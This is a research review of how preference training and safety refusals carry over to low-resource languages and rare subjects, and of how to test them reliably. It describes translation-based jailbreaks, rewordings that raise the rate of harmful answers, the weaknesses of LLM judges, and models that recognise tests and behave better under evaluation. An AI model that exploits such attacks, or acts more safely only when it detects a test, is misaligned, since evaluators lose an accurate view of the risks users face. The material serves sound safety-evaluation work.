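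For DPO, the shortfall from the best achievable result is at most proportional to C(global) × √ε, where C(global) is the largest answer ratio that any possible model could have. If that ratio has no upper limit, a model can satisfy the accuracy assumption and still have an infinite shortfall. For online RLHF, the shortfall is at most proportional to C(local) × √ε. C(local) is the largest ratio among models within a certain KL divergence of the starting model, so it is never larger than C(global) and can be much smaller. The online RLHF result needs one more assumption, that the reward model's scores also stay within fixed limits.

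DPO can shift probability to answers that appear in neither the starting model's output nor the preference data. Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B half the time each and never gives C, and that with β = 1 the ideal trained model would give A 60% of the time and B 40%. DPO scores an answer as β times the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one. A model that gives A 54.3% of the time, B 36.2% and C 9.5% has scores for A and B that are each only 0.1 too low. It ranks A and B correctly, and because the dataset contains no C answers, the loss does not penalize the probability it gives to C. With β = 0.1, the same error of 0.1 would leave 63% of the probability for C. DPO might still find the ideal model, but its loss does not rule out these faulty ones.

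In online RLHF, the KL penalty applies to answers the model writes itself. If the model started to give C, which the starting model never gave, the penalty would be infinite. More realistically, the starting model might give C once in a million answers. If the reward model's scores lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty's weight β is 1, training can multiply an answer's probability by at most e², or about 7.4, so C would remain very rare. But with β = 0.1 the limit is e²⁰, nearly 500 million, which is too high to keep C rare. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL divergence can still allow exponentially large probability ratios.

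Song and colleagues also tested the idea by adding an online KL penalty to DPO. The model writes answers during training so that the penalty can be calculated, but nobody has to judge them. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. Full online RLHF still had a higher win rate, so coverage probably isn't the whole explanation. They suggest that a separate reward model may also generalise better.

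### New answers are easier than new prompts

The proof covers unfamiliar answers but assumes that prompts come from the same distribution in training and in use, so it gives no guarantee for kinds of prompts missing from the data. During RLHF, a model can write any number of answers in Sinhala, but that doesn't help if the reward model has never learned to judge Sinhala.

Even a slice with a few prompts gets little protection, because ε is an average and, like overall accuracy, barely changes when errors are confined to a small slice. If scores and true rewards lie between −1 and 1, the largest possible squared error is 4, so a 0.01% slice with the worst possible scores throughout would add only 0.0004 to ε.

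Preference training can only learn which uncompared answers are good from features they share with compared ones. Song and colleagues simulated 100 possible answers, each described by 16 numerical features, and generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50. The best answer was not among those 50, but both DPO and online RLHF still made it more likely, because the comparisons contained enough information to estimate how much each feature contributed to an answer's quality. The researchers then trained DPO on comparisons among half of 500 answers that shared no features. The average probability of the unseen answers rose again, even though the data contained no information about which of them were good.

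A real reward model falls between these extremes. It uses the same features across many prompts, but nobody chose those features, and they may track an answer's wording more closely than its quality.

### Reward models on unfamiliar answers and subjects

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models on the same comparisons. An explicit reward model, the separate kind used in RLHF, calculates a score from the network's internal representation of the prompt and answer. An implicit reward model, the kind built into DPO, derives its score from the answer's probability.

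In a controlled experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen answers all agreed and the rejected ones all disagreed, each in one of four fixed wordings. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these answers perfectly. The researchers then reworded the answers, for example by replacing "yes" with "certainly". The explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models almost always preferred the answer that disagreed, ranking only about 2% of pairs correctly.

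The implicit models fail because raising the probability of one word can lower that of a synonym. Making "yes" more likely at some point in an answer, for example, can make "certainly" less likely there. An explicit model raises the score of any answer whose internal representation resembles that of the chosen one, whatever its wording. Razin and colleagues proved, for a simplified case with one-word answers and fixed representations, that an implicit model's accuracy on unseen words stays at exactly 50% no matter how long it is trained.

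They then used realistic data and six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set of reward models on 2,000 general chat comparisons and another on 1,000 comparisons of answers to mathematics problems. The table shows the reward models' average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat comparisons | 75.2% | 64.6% |
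| Chat | Chat with reworded or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics comparisons | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models cope better with new wording, but after training on chat, the implicit models were 10 points more accurate on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for future work. The last row matters most for rare subjects. Reward models with 97% accuracy on held-out mathematics comparisons scored close to chance on chat and code. A developer who tested them only on data like the training set would have missed this.

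The translation test paired English prompts with answers translated into French and Spanish. It therefore measures how a reward model handles unfamiliar wording, but not how well the model would serve someone who writes in French, let alone in a low-resource language.

Models other than these small ones also generalise unreliably. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed reward models for reasoning tasks and concluded that many, especially those that output only a score, become less accurate when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes.

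### Reward models in other languages

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) compared the accuracy of 25 reward models across languages in *M-RewardBench*. They translated about 2,870 English comparisons into 23 languages with Google Translate, then removed items with poor translations or with concepts that exist mainly in English. The LLM judges among the models, which are language models asked to pick the better answer, were 3 points less accurate on average than in English. Explicit and implicit reward models were more than 8 points less accurate on average, and the worst of them were more than 13 points less accurate.

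| Reward model | Portuguese | Chinese | Hindi | Hebrew | Persian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (LLM judge) | 83.9% | 83.1% | 83.2% | 82.4% | 81.9% |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B (explicit) | 79.4% | 79.0% | 72.9% | 64.0% | 74.2% |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO (implicit) | 73.4% | 69.3% | 59.4% | 59.8% | 57.5% |

Averaged over all the reward models, accuracy ranged from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese and tended to be higher in languages with more data. But accuracy can depend more on the reward model than on the language. GPT-4 Turbo was almost equally accurate in all five languages, while Tülu 2 was 16 points less accurate in Persian than in Portuguese.

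The loss also depends on the task. Among the ten best models, accuracy fell by about 6 points in both chat and safety but by only about 2 in reasoning, probably because the reasoning items consist of mathematics and code, which translation changes less. Higher average accuracy does not guarantee more consistent choices between languages. Gemma 2 9B was more accurate across languages than Llama 3 70B, but its choices in other languages matched its English choices less often.

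Some of the measured loss comes from translation errors. When Gureja and colleagues used a weaker translation system, accuracy fell by a further 1 to 3 points. The labels seem sound, since native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish agreed with 94% to 98% of them after the researchers cleaned the data. Every item began as an English prompt, so the benchmark leaves out questions that people ask mainly in other languages.

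Preference comparisons in English can help reward models judge responses in other languages. Hong, Lee and colleagues, in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, found that reward models trained in English were 3% to 4% more accurate in Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, on average, than reward models trained in those languages. The training data in those four languages were machine translations of the English data, so the result leaves open whether comparisons by native speakers would do better than English ones.

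This transfer can improve a language model's answers as well as a reward model's accuracy. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) trained a reward model in one language and used it to align a language model in another, for summarisation and open-ended dialogue. In the best cases, people preferred the aligned model's answers to the unaligned model's more than 70% of the time. A reward model from a different language sometimes worked better than one from the language being aligned.

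### Where the claim of chance accuracy comes from

Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) give a much bleaker figure in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*. They write that reward models of any size reach only 49% to 50% accuracy in low-resource languages, and conclude that alignment after pretraining can't work there. M-RewardBench, one of the two sources they cite, doesn't support the figure. The lowest score for any language among its ten best models is 57.5%, and it doesn't include Hausa, Igbo or Javanese, which Lucas and colleagues use as examples.

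The figure of 49% to 50% comes from the other source Lucas and colleagues cite, *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024). For experiments with Llama 2 7B, Shen, Tan and colleagues machine-translated the English comparisons in HH-RLHF into nine other languages and trained one reward model on all ten. Its accuracy averaged 63.3% across English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, and 49.4% across Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh Mongolian. A second version with extra training data reached 65.9% and 49.9%. The figure therefore covers only two versions of one reward model, averaged over five languages, and can't show that scale makes no difference. Llama 2 also dates from 2023. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that the figure comes mainly from this study and needs replication in more languages.

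Every language had the same translated set of comparisons, so a shortage of comparisons was not the cause either. Shen, Tan and colleagues blame the small amount of pretraining text in the five low-resource languages. Bad translation is another possible cause. They used a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, and if it garbled both answers in a Kamba pair, no reward model could identify the better one.

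Two of their other results make the pretraining explanation less certain. When they repeated supervised fine-tuning on a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining, the rate of harmful answers fell by 2.4 points in both the low-resource and the high-resource languages. RLHF also made the fine-tuned model worse in both groups, raising the harmful rate from 70.6% to 78.0% in the low-resource languages and from 57.4% to 66.0% in the high-resource ones. Since the reward model was better than chance in the high-resource languages, its poor accuracy in the low-resource ones can't be the only problem.

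Lucas and colleagues looked for the same problem within English, where translation plays no part. They tested 20 safety classifiers, which label content as harmful or harmless, on 50 English dialects. Without any dialect training, average accuracy was 82.8% in standard American English and 67.1% across the dialects. Training on labelled dialect examples reduced the gap to at most 0.2 points, although for six dialects the classifiers still missed harmful content about 6 points more often. The researchers take this remaining difference as evidence that pretraining sets a limit. But the labelled examples closed nearly all of the overall gap, which suggests that a shortage of labels is most of the problem when a model has already learned a language variety well.

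## How can behaviour on rare topics be tested reliably?

A test of behaviour on a rare topic usually compares two failure rates, such as how often a model helps with harmful requests in English and in Telugu. The rates can differ because of the model, the translation, the grading or chance. Faults in a test can make a gap look larger than it is or hide it. Researchers have studied these faults mainly in tests across languages, but most would also affect tests of obscure subjects and unusual situations.

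### A joint test in ten languages

The international network of AI safety institutes, a group of government bodies that test AI systems, ran into most of these faults in an exercise that ended in February 2025. Institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests, which covered two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The participants wanted to develop a common method and find out whether an LLM judge could grade as well as people.

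The full test had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, here meaning attempts to make the model override its instructions, for example by revealing a password. Another 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each covered intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes produced over 6,000 new translations, some by hand and some by machine, and native speakers checked them. Some languages got only part of the test. Farsi and Cantonese, for example, had no jailbreak prompts.

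Singapore's institute ran both models in all ten languages. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and whether it was a refusal. Human annotators also graded the answers, and their grades overrode the third model's where the two differed.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The institutes did not disclose which model was which. Results in other languages stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of English. Safeguards were strongest on intellectual property. They were weakest against jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave an acceptable answer only about half the time. On privacy, the safest other language scored higher than English by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other.

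Both models date from 2024, so the exercise is now more useful for learning about testing than about current models. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a July 2025 follow-up that tested models acting as agents in nine languages, using two judge models as well as human annotators. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) looked for later joint exercises and found none published.

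### Faults in translated prompts

A translation can change the meaning of a prompt. In the Malay version of the joint test, a request to forge handwriting became a request to copy it, which sounds more innocent. A model is more likely to help with that, and a grader working from the English original might count the help as a failure. A mistranslation can also hide a gap if it turns a dangerous request into a harmless one.

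For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues had native speakers check 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts from MultiJail, a widely used set of harmful requests. About 11% had noticeable faults or worse. One translation turned hot-wiring a car into warming it, and another turned drugging a drink into stealing it. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder a prompt was in one language than in English. Bad translations therefore seem to explain a few extreme results but not the overall pattern.

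An accurate translation can still be a poor test. The Cantonese annotators in the joint exercise applied Canadian law, under which the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poems had expired, so a prompt meant to test copyright violation no longer did. Zhang and colleagues' native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them. Some referred to American institutions or slurs that mean little elsewhere. The Farsi prompts were formal, but people may well chat with a model in informal Farsi, which is substantially different.

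Models also don't always answer in the language of the prompt. One of the two models in the joint exercise answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, so its safety score for Telugu partly measures how it behaves when writing English. The simplest remedy is to record the language of each answer and report results separately for each language. The Malay team suggested adding an instruction to answer in Malay, though users don't normally include one.

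To separate these influences, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats models as test-takers and prompts as questions:

P(safe answer) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. θ is how safe the model is in general, and δ adjusts that for the language. β is how hard the prompt is in English, γ is how much harder the language is for all models, and τ is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. Someone should check any prompt with a large τ. Six of the 50 most extreme τ values came from severe mistranslations, and about two would be expected by chance.

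The method needs answers from many models, because one model's failure on a prompt could mean either that the model is unsafe or that the prompt is hard. Zhang and colleagues used 61 combinations of model and settings. They also had to assume that each of 40 prompts, chosen by a statistical test, was about equally hard in every language. If those prompts were all harder in Swahili, the method would wrongly attribute some of the difficulty to the language as a whole.

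### Nonsense can count as safe or as harmful

A model that barely understands a language often produces answers that are useless to everyone. If graders accept anything without harmful content, these answers count as safe. The Telugu annotator in the joint exercise found that many answers were labelled "harmless" because they were unrelated to the prompt. If graders instead treat every non-refusal as a successful attack, the same answers count as harmful.

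The beginning of an answer can make a jailbreak look successful even when the complete answer contains nothing useful. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) reported a 43% attack success rate for harmful requests translated into Scots Gaelic. Its example was the beginning of an answer about making an explosive. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, sent GPT-4 the same request and read three complete answers. All three began much like the published excerpt, but none went on to give useful information.

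Souly and colleagues list the 2023 study among those that counted any answer without a refusal as a success. This description is too harsh, because the study's grading guidelines required at least one applicable action that would bring the user closer to the harmful goal, and had a separate category for nonsense. But that requirement is easy to meet, and a vague instruction to gather materials might be enough. The complete answers that Souly and colleagues published all respond to one request, so they give reason to doubt the 43% figure but don't provide a better one.

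StrongREJECT, the grading method they developed, measures how useful an answer is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An LLM judge rates how specific and how convincing the answer is from 1 to 5, and the method rescales both ratings to between 0 and 1. On 1,361 answers that people also graded, StrongREJECT scores were on average 0.01 higher than the human scores. Searching for refusal phrases, a common shortcut, gave scores that were 0.48 too high.

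The measured result depends heavily on the grader. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and sent them to three small open models. They counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of the four languages. The success rate was 96.0% when they graded answers by searching for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a Qwen3 model graded them by StrongREJECT's criteria. They read 50 answers from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. They had no human grades for the full set, so the 2.7% could be too low, but the 96.0% is clearly far too high.

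The usefulness of a model's harmful answers is the right measure of present danger, but a StrongREJECT score of 0 can mean either that the model refused or that it wrote nonsense. Nonsense stops being a protection once the model gets better at the language. A careful test therefore counts refusals, failures to understand and useful harmful answers separately. Zhang and colleagues did this for xAI's Grok models, the only family in their test that showed signs of not understanding. The models failed to understand in 2.2% of the answers checked, and correcting for this changed the attack success rate by less than 1%.

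### LLM judges can hide a gap

Human graders who know both a rare language and the subject are hard to find, so researchers often use an LLM judge. In the joint exercise, the judge and the human annotators disagreed most in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%), followed by Mandarin Chinese (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%), with 5% or less in the other four languages. The most common cause of disagreement was that the model gave a warning followed by harmful help, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. In Farsi, the judge also missed refusals unless they came at the start of an answer.

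The Japanese results show how such errors lower the measured failure rate. People found 81 of one model's 400 answers unacceptable, and the judge flagged only 41 of those 81. For the other model, people found 30 unacceptable answers and the judge flagged 11 of them. In neither case did the judge flag an answer that people had accepted. Using the judge alone would have put the first model's failure rate at about 10% instead of 20%. If a judge caught every failure in English but only half of those in Japanese, a model that failed 10% of the time in English and 20% in Japanese would appear equally safe in both.

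The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the automated results in the exercise looked fairly similar across languages, but that human reviewers then found errors in them, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi. Rechecking only the answers a judge has flagged would not reveal the failures it missed. In Japanese, the judge accepted 359 answers, including the 40 failures it missed. That is about one in nine, so a random sample of 50 accepted answers would probably have contained five or six.

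The human grades had weaknesses as well. Annotators could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them agree with the judge more often. Four reviewers of the Korean answers disagreed in several cases, and some changed their minds on a second reading. Several languages had only one annotator. Even so, real differences between the answers accounted for over 80% of the cases in which an answer was acceptable in one language but not in English.

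Judges do better in some languages. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on whether answers were safe with those of native speakers. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi, where 1 is perfect. But a judge that does well on one question may do poorly on another. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) tested fluency rather than safety in Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. Judges' scores for grammar had a correlation of 0.46 with native speakers' scores, but for correct use of the language the correlation was only 0.16, too weak to distinguish from chance.

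Many researchers don't check their LLM judges against people or reference answers. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used LLM judges. Eight never made this comparison, and three of those eight used the judge on text in low-resource languages. Others made the comparison only in English, where it is least likely to be needed.

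### How many prompts a test needs

If a model fails on a share p of the prompts in a slice, the chance of seeing no failures in n randomly chosen prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 3%, a test of 100 prompts has about a 5% chance of finding no failures, so the true rate could still be about 3% after such a result. In general, when a test of n prompts finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3 / n.

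| Prompts tested without a failure | Failure rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The calculation assumes that the prompts are drawn independently from the slice. Testing a model on a hundred rewordings of one question about organ pipes reveals little about how it behaves on other questions on the subject.

Comparing two slices takes more data. Suppose a model fails on 10 of 100 prompts in English and 20 of 100 in Korean. The standard error of the difference is 5 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 20 points. With 400 prompts in each language, at the same failure rates, the range would narrow to between 5 and 15 points. In the joint exercise, Japan's team reported that one model gave acceptable answers to 91.7% of 48 prompts in Japanese and 89.6% in English, a difference of one answer.

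Using the same prompts in both languages makes the comparison more precise, because the tester can focus on the prompts whose outcomes differed. In the joint exercise, 98 jailbreaks worked only in Korean and 29 only in English. If the two languages were equally vulnerable, we would expect about 64 of each, and chance would almost never produce such an uneven split.

### One answer per prompt

Models normally choose words partly at random, so they may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using the 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next word, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each.

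Zhang and colleagues collected ten answers per prompt and found that models' responses varied more between runs in low-resource languages. A single run is therefore an especially unreliable test of how a model responds to an individual prompt in those languages. The joint exercise used one answer per prompt, after trial runs in a few languages had given consistent overall results.

More runs are not always the best use of a budget. For n prompts with k answers each, the squared standard error of the average failure rate is

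B / n + W / (n × k)

B is how much the failure rate varies from prompt to prompt, and W is the average variation between answers to the same prompt. With a budget of 1,000 answers, asking 1,000 different prompts once each estimates the average failure rate more precisely than asking 100 prompts ten times each, because it reduces the error from B and leaves the error from W unchanged. Repeating prompts is worthwhile when the tester needs to know which prompts are risky, or has only managed to write 100 good prompts in the language being tested.

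Sampling many answers to the same prompt also gives a judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers to the same prompt.

### Averages over slices

In the joint exercise, both models' average results in French and English differed by only around 1%. Yet in French they did 6 to 8 points better on one set of privacy prompts and 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaks. The jailbreak results also varied widely by type of attack. In French, both models resisted more than 90% of attempts to disguise a forbidden request, but only about 20% of attempts to manipulate the output format.

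Reporting every slice separately also risks false positives. A test of two models in nine languages other than English and five harm categories allows 90 comparisons with English. Even if no real gaps existed, four or five of those comparisons would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A developer who finds one surprisingly bad slice should test it again with new prompts before concluding that the model is unsafe there.

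### Estimating very rare failures

If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt once in 10,000 tries, measuring the rate by ordinary sampling takes tens of thousands of answers. Angell and colleagues reduce that number with importance sampling. They draw answers from an unsafe version of the model, then correct for the difference between the two versions.

They create the unsafe version by activation steering. They record the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, calculate the average difference, and add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. Harmful answers become much more common. Each one then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

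estimated probability = (1 / k) × the sum of h(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ|x) / q(yᵢ|x)

Here k is the number of sampled answers, and h(yᵢ) is 1 if a judge finds answer yᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise. The probability of yᵢ given prompt x is p under the original model and q under the unsafe version. If the unsafe version writes 50 harmful answers in 500 tries, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original model, then each counts as 0.001 and the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

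The estimate becomes unstable if the original model writes a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version almost never writes. To reduce this risk, Angell and colleagues can blend the two models or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. On five small open models, their estimates mostly agreed with those from ordinary sampling, with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method also worked in tests for sycophancy and made-up facts, with 20 leading questions for each.

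The method requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. Its estimate also depends heavily on the judge. If the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the original model's harmless answers, the estimate will stay near or above 1 in 1,000 however safe the model is.

The wording of a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. One rewording of a request about spreading xenophobia raised the probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully from about one in a million to 19%.

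They then tried to forecast the worst case on unseen prompts. If F(t) is the share of test prompts whose probability of a harmful answer is at most t, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t is 1 − F(t)ⁿ. They estimated F from a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings. The forecasts closely matched the results on the other 70%.

But those unseen prompts were new wordings of the same 309 requests. The 30% used to make the forecast included, on average, between seven and eight rewordings of each request. The result shows that the method can predict how a model will respond to new wordings of familiar requests. Steering the model makes rare answers more common, but the tester still has to supply the prompts, so the method can't reveal a failure on Sinhala questions about medicines if nobody has included any.

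### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. It can recognise test prompts by their stock phrases, invented names or blunt harmful requests without context. If a model recognises English test prompts more easily than Telugu ones, the gap between the languages will look larger in the test than it is in use. If it recognises both, the test may miss failures in both. Testers can base prompts on real conversations and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions a test, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

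A model may also have trained on the test itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that most multilingual benchmarks are translations of older English ones, so a leak of the English prompts can affect every translation. The Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, recommends keeping some test sets private and replacing prompts regularly.

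### Advice for high-risk subjects

The Forum's advice, published in July 2026, covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Tests on these rare subjects in rare languages need writers and graders who know both the subject and the language. The Forum advises developers to validate LLM judges separately for each language and cultural context. It also recommends reporting how often graders disagreed, and breaking results down by language, type of harm and method of attack instead of giving a single score.

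Developers should test the model and the finished product separately, because a product may have filters that block harmful requests before they reach the model or stop its answers afterwards. A filter that works only in English and a model that fails to refuse need different fixes. For these subjects, the Forum also wants tests to measure how much the model adds to what a user could already do with other resources. That requires a separate baseline for each language, since a web search in one language may turn up far more than in another.

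The Forum prefers prompts written by native speakers to translations of English ones, because translations can miss harms that have no English equivalent. But if the Telugu and English prompts differ, a difference in failure rates may come from the prompts instead of the model. Zhang and colleagues know of no multilingual safety benchmark that is written by native speakers, comparable across languages and free of ambiguous prompts. Until one exists, a developer can use a checked set of translations to measure the gap between languages, and prompts by native speakers to look for failures that the translations would miss.

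## Do models refuse harmful requests as well in less-used languages?

In 2023, translating a harmful English request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic was often enough to get help from GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* reported that this worked for 79% of requests in low-resource languages and under 15% in high-resource ones, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies. The 79% counts a request as answered if any of four translations worked, so it can be much higher than the rate for a single language. For example, if four languages each worked for 30% of requests, independently of one another, at least one would work for 76%. The rate for Scots Gaelic alone was 43%.

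Since then, several generations of models have replaced that version of GPT-4, and some developers now include several languages in their refusal tests. But tests in the least-used languages mostly cover small open models, and results for the most capable models mostly cover major languages. How much of the 2023 gap remains therefore depends on the model and the language.

### Twelve European languages

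*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani) introduced RefusEU, a dataset of harmful requests and answers in 12 European languages. Its test set has 1,400 requests per language, 100 for each of 14 categories of harm. Language models wrote the requests directly in each language, which avoids translation errors but means the Latvian requests are not the same as the English ones. Two safety classifiers graded every answer, and GPT-4o mini decided when they disagreed.

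The table shows how often two of Meta's models gave harmful help.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| Spanish | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Polish | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Slovak | 12.2% | 2.4% |
| Lithuanian | 15.4% | 4.9% |
| Slovenian | 33.7% | 7.4% |
| Latvian | 34.6% | 5.6% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues class English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource and the other six languages as low-resource, although Polish and Czech have far more text than most of the world's languages. The smaller model gave harmful help to an average of 2.0% of requests in the high-resource languages and 18.5% in the low-resource ones, compared with 1.6% and 4.4% for the larger model. With 1,400 requests per language, chance can move even the highest of these rates by only about 2.5 points either way, so for this pair of models, the gap between the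 language groups really is smaller in the larger one.

In Qwen2.5 too, the 7-billion-parameter version loses more safety than the 14-billion one. But smaller models aren't always less safe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is much smaller than Llama 3.1 70B, yet it gave harmful help on no more than 2% of requests in any of the 12 languages. It almost always answered with the same one-sentence refusal in English, which is safe but doesn't help a Latvian speaker who can't read English.

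### Training on refusals in English only

Krasnodębska and colleagues also tested what happens when preference data cover only some of the languages. They started with versions of the two Llama models that other developers had edited to stop them refusing. They trained these with DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer refuses a harmful request and the rejected answer helps with it. The table gives the average rate of harmful help after training for each of the two groups of languages.

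| Preference data | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English (2,889 pairs) | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages (17,334 pairs) | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All 12 languages (34,668 pairs) | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Training on English preference pairs alone removed most of the harmful answers, even in languages missing from the data. But after this training, the larger model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Six times as many pairs, all in high-resource languages, lowered its average for low-resource languages only to 5.2%, while pairs in all 12 languages lowered it to 0.8%. This is good evidence that a lack of preference pairs in a language can weaken refusals in that language, even when the model is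 fairly large and writes it well.

The smaller model did better in low-resource languages after English-only training than after training on all 12 languages. One likely reason is that it often stopped answering in the user's language, and a model that switches to English can use the refusals it learned in English. After English-only training, the share of answers in the right language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The larger model almost always answered in the user's language, so it could not benefit in this way.

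Training also carried over unevenly between languages. When the smaller model was trained on English pairs alone, it gave harmful help on 6.2% of Latvian requests. When it was trained on Latvian pairs alone, it did so on 8.1% of Latvian requests but 35.0% of English ones. Training carried over better between related languages. The rate was 1.9% in Portuguese after training in Spanish, and 2.1% in Spanish after training in Portuguese.

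These experiments may overstate how far English comparisons carry over to a model that has had no safety training. Meta had already trained both models to refuse, and the later editing may not have removed all of that training, so the English pairs may have revived what remained.

### Small models in languages with little text

The gaps are much wider in languages with less text than Latvian. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) sorted 18 languages into four tiers by the amount of training data available. The top tier contains English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French, and the bottom tier contains Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese. They machine-translated 385 harmful requests and sent them to three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

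Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse about 8% of the requests in the top tier of languages and nearly 80% in the bottom tier. In the bottom tier, Qwen2.5 7B failed to refuse about 55%, and Aya Expanse 8B, which its developer built for multilingual use, about 35%. Results also varied within the bottom tier. Llama's failure rate was at least 97% in Yoruba, Zulu and Scottish Gaelic, which implies an average of about 50% in Guaraní and Javanese.

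The amount of text in a language is only a rough guide to how well a model refuses harmful requests in it. Swahili is in the third tier, but Qwen failed to refuse 96% of the Swahili requests and Aya failed to refuse 95%, far above each model's average for the bottom tier. Testing only the lowest-resource languages would have missed one of the worst results, in a language that tens of millions of people speak.

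In Minionese, Ifebi and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever a classifier did not label the answer a refusal. They excluded answers that were very short or in the wrong language, but a long, meaningless answer in Yoruba would still count. The test by Nguyen and colleagues, which included Zulu and Guaraní, showed how far such a count can exceed the share of answers that are both harmful and useful. So Minionese shows that models largely stop refusing in some languages, but not how often they gave dangerous help.

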